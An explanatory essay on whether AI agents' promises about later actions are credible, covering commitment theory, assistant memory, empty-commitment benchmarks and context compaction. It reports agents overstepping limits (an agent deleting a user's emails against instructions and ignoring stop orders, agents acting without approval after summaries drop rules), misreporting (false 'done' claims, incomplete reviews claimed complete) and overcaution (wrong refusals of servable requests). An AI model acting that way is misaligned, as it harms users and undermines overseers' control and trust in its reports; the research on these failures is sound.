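# What makes an AI agent's promises about its future behaviour credible to users

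## What is an AI agent's promise, and who owes it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. The policy institute New America lists the usual parts in *AI Agents and Memory*: the model, an "orchestrator" that plans the steps and picks the tools, outside tools such as a calendar or a mailbox, and a memory that carries information from one session to the next. Agents often make statements about what they will do later, such as "I'll remind you on Friday" or "I won't delete anything without asking". Users plan around these statements, for example by not setting an alarm of their own or by giving the agent access to an account they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

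Reputation, contracts and courts back the promises people make to each other. These safeguards are hard to apply to an AI agent, because the conversation in which it made a promise may be over by the time the promise falls due, the company may have replaced the model, and the agent owns nothing that a disappointed user could claim.

Suppose a user has a free trial of a streaming service that becomes a paid subscription at noon on Friday. On Monday the user gives an assistant access to the mailbox that holds the sign-up confirmation and asks it to cancel the trial on Friday morning. The assistant replies that it will, which is a promise to act, and adds that it won't delete any email without asking first, which is a promise to refrain.

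### Promises and what resembles them

A promise, or commitment, is a statement by which an agent takes on an obligation to a user to do or not do something after the current exchange. Several other kinds of sentence look similar.

A prediction ("the subscription will probably start at noon") makes a claim about the world. If it turns out false, the agent was mistaken but has let nobody down. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh marks this difference by separating practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, to the truth of a claim. A stated plan ("I'm going to look in the account settings") describes actions the agent may change without asking anyone. A capability claim ("I can cancel subscriptions") leaves open whether the agent will do so.

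For *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built software that picks promises out of agents' replies, so they had to draw these distinctions sharply. They leave out capability statements, advice to the user ("you could set a phone alarm"), narration of a step that the agent takes at once ("let me check that") and polite closings. They count offers separately, and also promises that wait for the user's next message. An agent that says it will review a file once the user sends it will run again when the file arrives, but no one can assume that an agent will run at a promised time such as Friday morning.

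It is harder to tell whether an assistant has made a promise when it acknowledges an instruction. Suppose the user writes "never delete my email without asking" and the assistant answers "Understood". *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) holds that a successful request or order creates a specific commitment in the hearer, and on that view "Understood" is a promise. A stricter reading suits a user who wants to know what to rely on. On this reading, the assistant has confirmed that it received the message but hasn't said what it takes the rule to cover, such as whether it must ask before emptying the spam folder. The instruction may well affect what the assistant does, but the assistant makes a promise only when it states what it will or won't do.

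Singh treats a commitment as a public relationship between two parties, which arises from what the debtor has communicated and from the conventions around it. On this account software can make a promise, even though nobody is sure that a language model has the intentions that promising might seem to require. An airline that books 120 passengers on a plane with 100 seats, for example, has a commitment to every ticket holder, though it can't have the goal of boarding them all. In the same way, a user who reads "I'll cancel it on Friday" can hold the assistant to it, whether or not the model intended anything. Singh grants that a commitment is more likely to succeed when the debtor is competent and its own goals support the commitment. The model's inner workings therefore matter a good deal for whether to believe the promise, but they don't determine whether a promise exists.

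### The parts of a promise

Singh's 1999 paper, the usual starting point for formal work on the subject, represents a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). A debtor x owes a creditor y the condition p, and both belong to a group G, whose norms apply and which settles disputes between them. Singh left out time for simplicity, but time is central to a trial that ends at noon on Friday. In a later, six-part form used by Tang and colleagues, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ has lifted the obligation. The assistant's two promises fit this form as follows.

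| Part | Cancelling the trial | Not deleting email |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | the assistant, or someone behind it | the assistant, or someone behind it |
| Creditor (y) | the user | the user |
| Condition (φ) | Friday morning comes | the user has not approved the deletion |
| Action (α) | cancel the trial | leave the email alone |
| Time window (δ) | Friday, before noon | as long as the assistant has access to the mailbox |
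| Release (ρ) | the user decides to keep the subscription | the user lifts the rule |

The assistant has to keep the promise to cancel only once, and the user can check the result after noon on Friday. It has to keep the promise about email at every step it takes in the mailbox. A single lapse breaks that promise, and the assistant can't finish keeping it while it still has access.

Singh also requires us to judge a commitment by the state of the world, unless the commitment is itself about what somebody believes. Promising to make the sky green is different from promising to make it look green to the creditor. By this standard, an assistant that reports the trial as cancelled while the subscription goes ahead has broken its promise, even if the user is content for the moment.

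A commitment can also end or pass to someone else. In Singh's scheme, the parties can create a commitment, and the debtor can discharge it by bringing about the promised condition or cancel it within the rules of the group. The creditor or the group can also release the debtor. Delegation passes the debt to a new debtor, and assignment passes the claim to a new creditor. Singh thinks the terms for revoking a promise matter as much as the terms for fulfilling it. One reason is that the effect of withdrawing depends on when the debtor does it. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out a life cycle in which a commitment stays conditional until the condition it depends on comes true. A debtor who withdraws before then terminates the commitment, while one who withdraws afterwards violates it. If the assistant writes on Wednesday that it can't get into the streaming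 account, the user still has time to cancel the trial by hand. If it waits until Friday afternoon to send that message, it has already broken its promise.

### What the assistant carries from Monday to Friday

On Monday the promise is a sentence in a conversation. The assistant can act on it on Friday only if some trace of it lasts until then, and a language model's software can store information in three places.

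The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of tool calls. When a long task fills the window, an agent may replace the older text with a summary (called context compaction), which may omit the promise. A new conversation starts with a new window.

A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how it turns the text in its window into a reply. Training sets these weights, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. All users of a model version share the same weights. Companies may train later models on users' chats, as OpenAI does with personal accounts that leave the relevant setting on, but this isn't a practical way to keep track of one person's Friday appointment.

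Persistent memory is information that the software stores outside the model and puts back into the context window in later sessions. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, describe the typical entries as separate inferences about the user, written in ordinary language. A promise that has to outlast its conversation depends on this storage or on another tool outside the model, such as a scheduler.

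In late 2026, the main consumer assistants all have such a memory, built in different ways. Claude saves individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The user can read, edit or delete each topic, or tell Claude to remember something. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations when the user asks about them. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. But if an organisation has set its own retention period, an entry that hasn't been updated for longer than that can disappear, and a promise due in six months could disappear with it.

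ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories, notes it wrote mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a stronger version, says the process revises entries as time passes, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can review a summary of the result, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary omits some of what ChatGPT may draw on, and that memory doesn't retain every detail of every conversation.

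OpenAI has tested how well this works. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company's scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time. The tests cover facts about users and their preferences, so they don't measure whether ChatGPT remembers its own promises. The preference score comes closest to the promise about email, since both involve a standing constraint that later conversations have to respect. ChatGPT still missed more than a quarter of the preference test cases, which is a high failure rate for that kind of rule.

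According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or material from connected Google apps would help with the answer. Users can also ask it to remember particular things. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a newer page that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete this information and see a history of changes. Google officially offers the page only to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

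These memories are about the user, and none of the three companies' descriptions of them mentions a separate list of what the assistant owes. Monday's promise might be saved as ongoing work or as a line in a summary, but that depends on a process that selects what will be useful for future answers. Even if the promise is saved, a memory entry can't start a task on Friday by itself. If the assistant can't run until the user writes again, its promise was what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, one that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out.

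### Who the debtor is

When an assistant writes "I'll cancel it on Friday", the "I" could refer to at least five things: the running conversation, the model version, the deployed agent with its memory, the operator or the provider. The opening story of *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which agent is responsible for an action. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the decision. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty deters only if it falls on the entity that misbehaved. A practical way to test each candidate is therefore to ask what it could lose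 by breaking the promise.

The running conversation made the promise, and it has the least to lose. It consists of one context window and the computation that works on it. When the user closes it on Monday, nothing remains to penalise, and on Friday another run of the model will cancel the trial or fail to. (An agent that works on one task for days without a break is a partial exception.)

The model version lasts longer, and the same weights may well still be in service on Friday. But they contain no record of this promise, and they have no money or property. The company could retrain or withdraw the model. It won't do so over one forgotten free trial in a system that serves millions of people, but it might if broken promises were widespread.

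The deployed agent is the combination of model, tools, memory and permissions that the user thinks of as "my assistant". It is the only software candidate that can carry this promise through to Friday. The user can penalise it by withdrawing its access to the mailbox, wiping its memory or no longer giving it work, but it is much less clear than with a human assistant whether the prospect of such losses changes its behaviour. Its identity is also loose. If the company puts a new model under the same memory, the user has the same assistant with possibly different habits. The agent lacks what Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity, that of a stable unit with coherent goals that consequences can usefully target. They contrast this with "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human or company in charge.

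The operator, the business or person that deploys the model as an agent, can lose a customer or have to give a refund. The provider, the company that trains and serves the model, can lose subscribers and its reputation. A person who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly is dealing with one company in both roles. Probably nobody at the company knows that its assistant promised anything on Monday, so the fear of losing a customer can't prompt anyone there to check on the trial. That fear can only work in advance, by giving the company a reason to build an assistant that keeps its promises in general.

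An assistant's promise may not commit the company behind it. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result in the theory of commitments, that one agent can't directly commit another. But according to Singh, a party can come to owe a commitment through someone else's words if it said something earlier that makes those words binding. A company that advertises an assistant as able to manage subscriptions has arguably done so, though that doesn't settle whether a court would agree.

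The role is best divided between the deployed agent, which has to hold the promise and carry it out, and the company, which stands behind it as the party with something to lose. Singh's theory allows this because an agent can consist of other agents, much as a corporation signs contracts as one party. Singh (2019) adds, in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, that a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it. But this arrangement leaves the user without a neutral referee. In Singh's example of a sale on eBay, eBay may penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods, whereas someone who complains to the platform about a consumer assistant is usually complaining to the company that made it.

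### Three conditions for a kept promise

Credible, trustworthy and trusted are easy to confuse. A promise is credible if the user has reason, apart from the agent's own assurance, to expect the agent to keep it. An agent is trustworthy if it tends to keep its promises, and trusted if the user relies on it, wisely or not. A new assistant may be trustworthy while its promises are not very credible, because its users have no evidence yet. An unreliable assistant can make a credible promise if a third party holds a large deposit that the assistant or its operator would forfeit if the promise were broken. Many people have presumably trusted a chatbot that offered to remind them of something but had no way to do it.

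For the assistant to cancel the trial, three things have to be true on Friday morning. It can do it: it is running, and the streaming service lets it in. It still holds the promise, in a form that it can act on. And it chooses to do it, which means no more than that the system, with the ability and the promise both in place, produces the cancellation and not something else. The chance that all three hold is a product:

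P(kept) = P(can) × P(still holds, given that it can) × P(chooses, given both)

With invented but plausible figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. Each step succeeds at least 90% of the time, but the trial still turns into a paid subscription nearly one time in four. Each figure is conditional on the ones before it, so a test that puts the promise in front of the model and watches what it does estimates only the last figure. The result can be near 100% even for an assistant that forgets half of what it has promised.

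The promise about email is different because any agent can refrain from deleting things. Nearly all the risk is that the agent will forget or override the rule, and that risk recurs with every action. If the assistant has a 0.999 chance of respecting the rule at each step, and lapses are independent, its chance of getting through 200 steps without a lapse is about 0.82.

Records and penalties can change these probabilities or help the user estimate them. A scheduled task that starts the agent on Friday and gives it the instruction raises the chance that it can act and the chance that it still holds the promise. A financial penalty on the operator for failures can raise any of the three probabilities, if the operator can change how the agent behaves. A log of past promises may not change the probabilities, but it lets the user estimate them instead of guessing. It also helps to know which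 probability is low. In the example, making the assistant certain to be able to cancel would raise the total from 0.77 to only 0.81, while making it certain to remember would raise it to about 0.86.

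## Can the agent do what it promises?

Anyone who makes a promise implies that they can keep it, so nobody can consistently say "I promise to come, but I'm not able to". *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) counts the ability to keep a promise among the preparatory conditions of promising, which must hold for a promise to be free of defects. The speaker must actually have this ability, and sincerely believing that they have it doesn't satisfy the condition.

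A defective promise may still be a promise. Searle's *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969) already allowed for this, and Searle and Vanderveken give the example of a promise to do something the hearer doesn't want. If inability works the same way, which seems natural, an assistant that can't send reminders still takes on an obligation when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow", even though it is bound to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a different kind of bad promise, in which someone agrees to lunch with no intention of turning up. The hearer would have to know the speaker's intentions to detect that defect, but can detect inability just by knowing what tools the assistant has.

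An assistant that runs only when the user writes almost certainly can't keep a promise to send a reminder later, even with a perfect memory and a strong motive.

### Empty, unanchored and false

Tang and colleagues turn Searle's condition into a test that software can apply. A promise passes if the agent could take some sequence of steps to carry out the promised action within the time window when the condition comes true. The available steps depend on the agent's tools and on four facts about its runtime: whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule actions or react to events, keep memory across sessions, and create obligations for other people. The operator fixes these before the agent replies, so a checker can spot an empty commitment from a single reply, before anyone relies on it. If the agent forgets or breaks a feasible promise, nobody can detect that until later.

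An agent's promise can be empty in three ways. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" without access to email. In a temporal failure, the agent won't be running when it has to act, and nothing will start it. In an agentive failure, somebody else has to act ("A colleague will call you back") and the agent can't pass the job on. One agent can't directly commit another, but Searle and Vanderveken point out that it can promise to see to it that somebody else acts. A tool for opening support tickets gives it a way to do that.

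Having the right tool makes a promise feasible, but the agent still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent makes the enabling tool call in the same turn, for example by creating the reminder it has just promised, and unanchored if it doesn't. The user may read the same sentence in both cases. An agent can also make a false action claim, such as writing "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when it has set no reminder. This isn't strictly a promise, because it describes the past, but it gives the user the same reason not to set an alarm.

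### How often models promise what they can't do

To measure these failures, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite an answer like "I'll get back to you". Of these, 93 were for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each were for monitoring something, arranging a callback from a person, delivering something later, and remembering something for next time. They put the requests to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts across sessions, or a way to pass work to a human team. In half the runs, the model was given a short paragraph of facts about the runtime. In the other half, it had to infer them from its tools, which is how Tang and colleagues say real deployments work. The model acted as either a general assistant or a support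 agent for a utility company.

Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 together produced 23,440 replies. These are small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, whose weights anyone can download. A separate run collected 5,860 replies from GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, this model nearly matches the company's more expensive GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work.

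As general assistants with no tools and no information about their runtime, the small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and a false action claim in 8.7%. Their failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It declined openly or explained how the user could get the result some other way in 81.6%, compared with 41.2% for the small models.

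Each extra tool removed the failures it was suited to and few others. The open-weight models' failure rate was 14.8% with a scheduler, 28.8% with memory and 23.7% with tickets. With the scheduler, temporal failures fell from 54.8% of the models' promises to 0.2%, but almost a third of the promises were still capability failures, such as offers to email something. Failures also varied with the agent's role. Without tools, agentive failures made up 1.3% of the general assistant's promises and 27.3% of the support agent's, presumably because a support agent speaks for an organisation whose staff it can't direct.

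Even with a scheduler, the small models left 7.6% of the promises that needed a call unanchored, against 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But GPT-6.1 Sol backed only 34.8% of its replies with a scheduler call, although the scheduler could serve 193 of the 293 requests. Tang and colleagues conclude that it avoids failure by deferring and asking rather than by using its tools. That is a little harsh, because many of its other replies asked for a detail first, such as the time of the reminder, and the test stopped before the user could answer. The test therefore can't show whether the model would then have set the reminder.

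The 45.9% figure is also uncertain. The researchers used one model to pick out promises, fixed rules to decide in most cases whether they were feasible, and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the replies. They compared the results with two human annotators' labels on a sample of 300 replies. This method caught 92% of the failures that the annotators found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their standard. Its typical mistake was to count a refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. If we discard all such false alarms and add nothing for missed failures, the rate is still at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's own rate of 4.4% is less reliable because it graded its own replies, though its grading would have to be very lenient to explain the whole gap.

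The 45.9% figure covers only requests for something to be done later, which people rarely made in the public chatbot logs that the researchers searched, so it does not measure how often users meet empty promises in everyday use. The researchers took 114 of the test requests from voice-assistant commands and 26 from customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates. Without tools, the small models failed on 26.2% of the voice commands, 12.0% of the support messages and 51.7% of the template requests. In logs of tool-less ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.39 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, after correcting for false alarms. The benchmark is informative about what happens when a user asks for something to be done later, which is the case that matters to somebody with a trial to cancel.

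The tools in the test were mock-ups that always returned a fixed result, and the checker looked only for the right kind of call, so a reminder set for 9 pm would count as backing a promise for 9 am. This was generous to Llama 3.1, which called the memory tool in 62.8% of its replies in the memory set-up, though only 50 of the 293 requests asked it to remember anything for later. Saving a note about a reminder also doesn't make the agent run when the reminder is due.

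### Why "I'll remember" fails most

Without tools, the small models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, averaged over both roles. They failed on 47% of requests for later delivery, 28% of reminders, 24% of callbacks and 19% of monitoring requests. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to what a cooperative answer sounds like. Someone who says "remember that I'm allergic to shellfish" expects to hear "I'll remember", and the models made a promise in 80.2% of their replies to such requests. They made one in only 18.4% of replies to reminder requests, where they more often said that they couldn't set alarms and explained how to set one on a phone.

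Another reason may be that "I'll remember" is true for a while, because the mention of the allergy is still in the context window. Nothing looks wrong until the user opens a new chat. The assistant's promise not to delete email without asking carries the same risk.

False action claims were more common when the models had a memory tool than in any other set-up, at 10.4% of replies. These were typically claims to have saved a preference when the model had made no call to save it. If an assistant displays its saved memories, the user can check whether the entry is there.

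### Three ways to fix it

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open-weight models. The one that takes the least computation adds a few sentences to the model's instructions about when it runs, what it remembers and whom it can contact. A "capability card" also gives directives, such as "Never promise a later action you have not scheduled", and names the tool to call. The third remedy, which takes the most computation, checks each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any the checker flags. The table gives the resulting rates for the general assistant. A wrong refusal is a reply that declines a request the set-up could have served.

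| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrong refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Give directives | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

When a model has no tools, stating the facts nearly halves its failures without making it less useful, since it couldn't have done what was asked anyway. When the model has a scheduler, stating the facts doesn't help. The directives work very well without tools but are a poor trade-off with a scheduler. Because the scheduler can serve about two thirds of the requests, they prevent roughly four failures per hundred requests but add roughly six wrong refusals. In these refusals the assistant is honest about what it will do but wrong about what it could do, so the user has to set a reminder that the assistant could have set.

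Checking and rewriting performs best, but the test overstates its benefit because the same checker selects the replies to rewrite and measures the result. Any failure the checker misses is neither rewritten nor counted. The method also requires checking every reply, and it lost more useful answers in the memory set-up, where wrong refusals rose by five percentage points. Failures on requests to remember persisted under all three remedies. Without tools, the models still failed on 56% of these requests with the facts, 28% with the directives and 14% with rewriting.

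None of the fixes gets a model to reliably call the scheduler when it promises a reminder. The facts describe what the model can do between turns but don't instruct it to do anything now. The card does, but the share of unanchored promises stayed about the same, and the models mostly responded by promising less. The rewrite comes after the model has finished with its tools and changes only the text, so it can withdraw a promise but can't anchor it. The user then learns that no reminder exists, which is an improvement, but still has no reminder. Tang and colleagues didn't test an obvious next step, which would be to return a flagged reply to the model with its tools still available.

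### When the agent says it is done

GPT-6.1 Sol made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies, but those exchanges were short, and whether an action had been done usually depended on a single tool call. Frontier agents have a much worse record on longer jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before release. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the tool-call records to see whether the agent had read at least one distinctive line of every file.

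The agent had not opened every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents explicitly claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. GPT-5.6-sol, an earlier OpenAI model, made the false claim in 34 of its 100 runs. Smyth and colleagues used different models and tasks from Tang and colleagues, so we can't tell how much of GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record comes from the model and how much from the short exchanges.

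Cancelling a subscription may involve signing in, finding the right page, turning down a discount and confirming twice, so it is more like a file review than a reminder. If the assistant reports on Friday that it has cancelled the trial, the streaming service's confirmation is better evidence than the assistant's report.

### The Friday cancellation, three times

Suppose first that the assistant can only read the user's mailbox. It can't keep the promise "I'll cancel it on Friday morning" for two reasons. Nothing will start the assistant on Friday, which is a temporal failure, and it can't access the streaming account, which is a capability failure. Adding a scheduler would fix only the temporal failure. The assistant would run on Friday and find the sign-up email, but it still couldn't cancel anything. On Monday it should tell the user that it can't cancel the account, and perhaps look up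 the cancellation instructions.

Suppose an agent has both a scheduler and access to the user's streaming account, and it promises to cancel a trial on Friday morning. If it doesn't create a scheduled task, the promise is unanchored, meaning nothing is set up to make the agent act on Friday. The agent could have kept its word, but unless the user messages it that morning, the trial will become a paid subscription, just as it would if the agent had no tools.

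The promise is anchored if, on Monday, the assistant creates a task that will start the assistant on Friday with the instruction to cancel. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT confirms a new task in the conversation and lists it on a page called Scheduled, where the user can review its instructions and timing. The user can check that page in a few seconds and catch both an unanchored promise and a false "Done, I've scheduled it". Exact times require an eligible paid plan, but free accounts get a window such as "morning", which should be enough for a noon deadline.

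An assistant may be unable to keep even an anchored promise. Scheduled tasks can use supported apps, but if the streaming service isn't one of them and the task has no other way into the account, it can only remind the user to cancel. An action that changes data outside ChatGPT may also need the user's approval, and OpenAI says the task pauses until the user gives it. If the user is in meetings and doesn't approve the cancellation before the trial ends, the subscription begins. Archiving or deleting Monday's chat also pauses the task. If the service lets a cancelled trial run to the end of its term, the assistant should cancel on Monday, while the user is there to approve it, instead of promising to cancel on Friday.

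## Will the agent still hold the promise when it falls due?

An assistant that could cancel the trial on Monday may no longer hold the promise by Friday. The promise may have dropped out of the text the model reads, or it may still be there but the company has changed the model.

### An inbox too big for the context window

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, to help clear out her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting anyway. Yue's screenshot shows a command to trash every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She used her phone to send three orders to stop, a minute apart, but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

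Goldman (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks when Yue tried it on a test inbox. Yue says it failed on the real inbox because that inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue's own account. It fits the lack of trouble with the small inbox, but it explains only why the agent started deleting. Yue sent her orders to stop after the deletions had begun, so the compaction that lost her first instruction can't have removed those orders too. Perhaps the agent didn't read new messages until it had finished a batch of commands.

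Afterwards the agent apologised and added "It won't happen again", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If this new promise existed only in the conversation, the next compaction could remove it too.

### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compaction procedure. After each turn, the software around the model counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context window. When the count reaches a set limit, typically 90–95% of the window, the software prompts a model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the conversation and opens a new window containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.

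A rule that the user typed an hour earlier stays in the agent's context only if the summary includes it. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule that is left out once stays out unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

An agent is much less likely to lose track of its goals than of its prohibitions. A half-written program shows what the agent was working on, and the agent can reread its files to recover the details. But nothing in a half-sorted mailbox shows that the user wanted to approve each deletion. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, but needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a progress report naturally covers what the agent has done and what comes next. The report can read as complete even if it leaves out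 everything the agent must not do.

Real conversations show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents. A language model judged which constraints the next summary had kept. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch and 35.9% of those about how to work.

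"I won't delete anything without asking" is a prohibition in this sense. The research on compaction has tested only rules set by users and operators, not promises made by the agent. But an agent's promise is part of the same conversation, and there is no reason to expect the summariser to keep it more reliably than it keeps those rules.

### How much gets lost

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summarisers kept 17% of them on average. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact the configurations of 20 real agents, using the prompt from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The model kept 53% of the safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five. If each round independently kept 53%, only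 about 4% would remain after five, so the rules that survive the first round seem somewhat more durable than the rest.

| Test | Rules kept |
|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions, all user constraints | 81% |
| The same sessions, instructions about what not to do | 63% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, safety rules after one compaction | 53% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, safety rules after five compactions | 10% |
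| Wang and colleagues, rules inserted into long histories | 17% |

The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for someone who uses a leading assistant. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, and the researchers inserted the rules into conversations that they had mostly assembled from separate ones. But the one proprietary model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, was also unreliable, keeping between 6.7% and 98% of the rules depending on the kind of conversation. Retention was much higher with shorter histories, at about 90% for 10,000 tokens in sessions with tools. Rules also tended to last better when they came late in the conversation, or when the user repeated them or called them important, though no wording guaranteed that they would be kept. A promise made at the start of a long job is therefore at particular risk of being lost.

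The losses also build up with repeated summaries. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a piece of software from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. These losses can't explain why some of the agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary was written. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

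### From a lost rule to a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule may still happen to follow it. To measure how often such an agent breaks the rule, Wang and colleagues re-created Yue's case. They asked an agent to suggest deletions in a mailbox and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletion, and the agent deleted email in 30 of the sessions.

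The summary had lost the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent went on to delete email in 28 of those. It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions in which the rule survived. The total risk is therefore:

P(deletes) = 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08 ≈ 0.30

Nearly all of it comes from the sessions in which the rule was lost. When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the task changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email, which a reminder about approval only partly corrects. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened on her computer.

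In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models would follow nine workplace rules, such as not emailing anyone outside the company and not making purchases above $100. Each model worked for a while with a rule in its context, then received a request it could satisfy only by breaking that rule. No model broke the rule when the full conversation was available. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of 189 episodes. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never seen the rule, they broke it 47% of the time.

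Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for house rules that a model couldn't have guessed, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The promise about email is much more like a house rule, because deleting old newsletters is normal and helpful, and an assistant's only reason to hold back would be that this user asked it to.

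Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is probably high for everyday use. When Chen varied the length, the violation rate was 7% with summaries of up to 300 words and 28% with summaries of up to 15 words. But these figures mostly describe a single compaction, and with four in a row the rate reached 78%.

Shortening the conversation is harmless if the summary keeps the limits on what the agent may do. Ying and colleagues tested this by giving five models four operational tasks, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release but waiting for the person in charge to approve before doing so. The agents exceeded their authority in none of 100 runs with the full conversation, none of 100 with a summary that kept the limits, and 87 of 100 with a summary that omitted them.

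The 87% isn't a forecast, because the researchers left the limits out deliberately and chose four tasks that had already produced many violations. The experiment can't show how often real summaries lose a limit. Across the full set of ten tasks from which the four were chosen, the rate without the limits was 62%. Keeping the limits in view also doesn't always reduce violations to zero. In a separate experiment on six other tasks, agents that had every limit in view still overstepped in 9.3% of runs when the forbidden action was available. An agent with the promise in its context is therefore much more likely to keep it, but not certain to.

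### Acting at the right moment

The promise about email has to be in the context whenever the assistant works in the mailbox. The promise to cancel the trial matters only on Friday morning, but the assistant has to remember it then without the user bringing it up. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention later, as opposed to recalling a fact when asked.

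In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models recall a fact when asked and how well they raise it unasked. In a typical test, a user mentions that there is a cello in the trunk of the taxi, talks about other things for a while and then says "I've arrived". A good assistant would remind the user about the cello. When asked directly about facts like this one, GPT-4o was right at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. When it had to raise the matter unasked, its success rate fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

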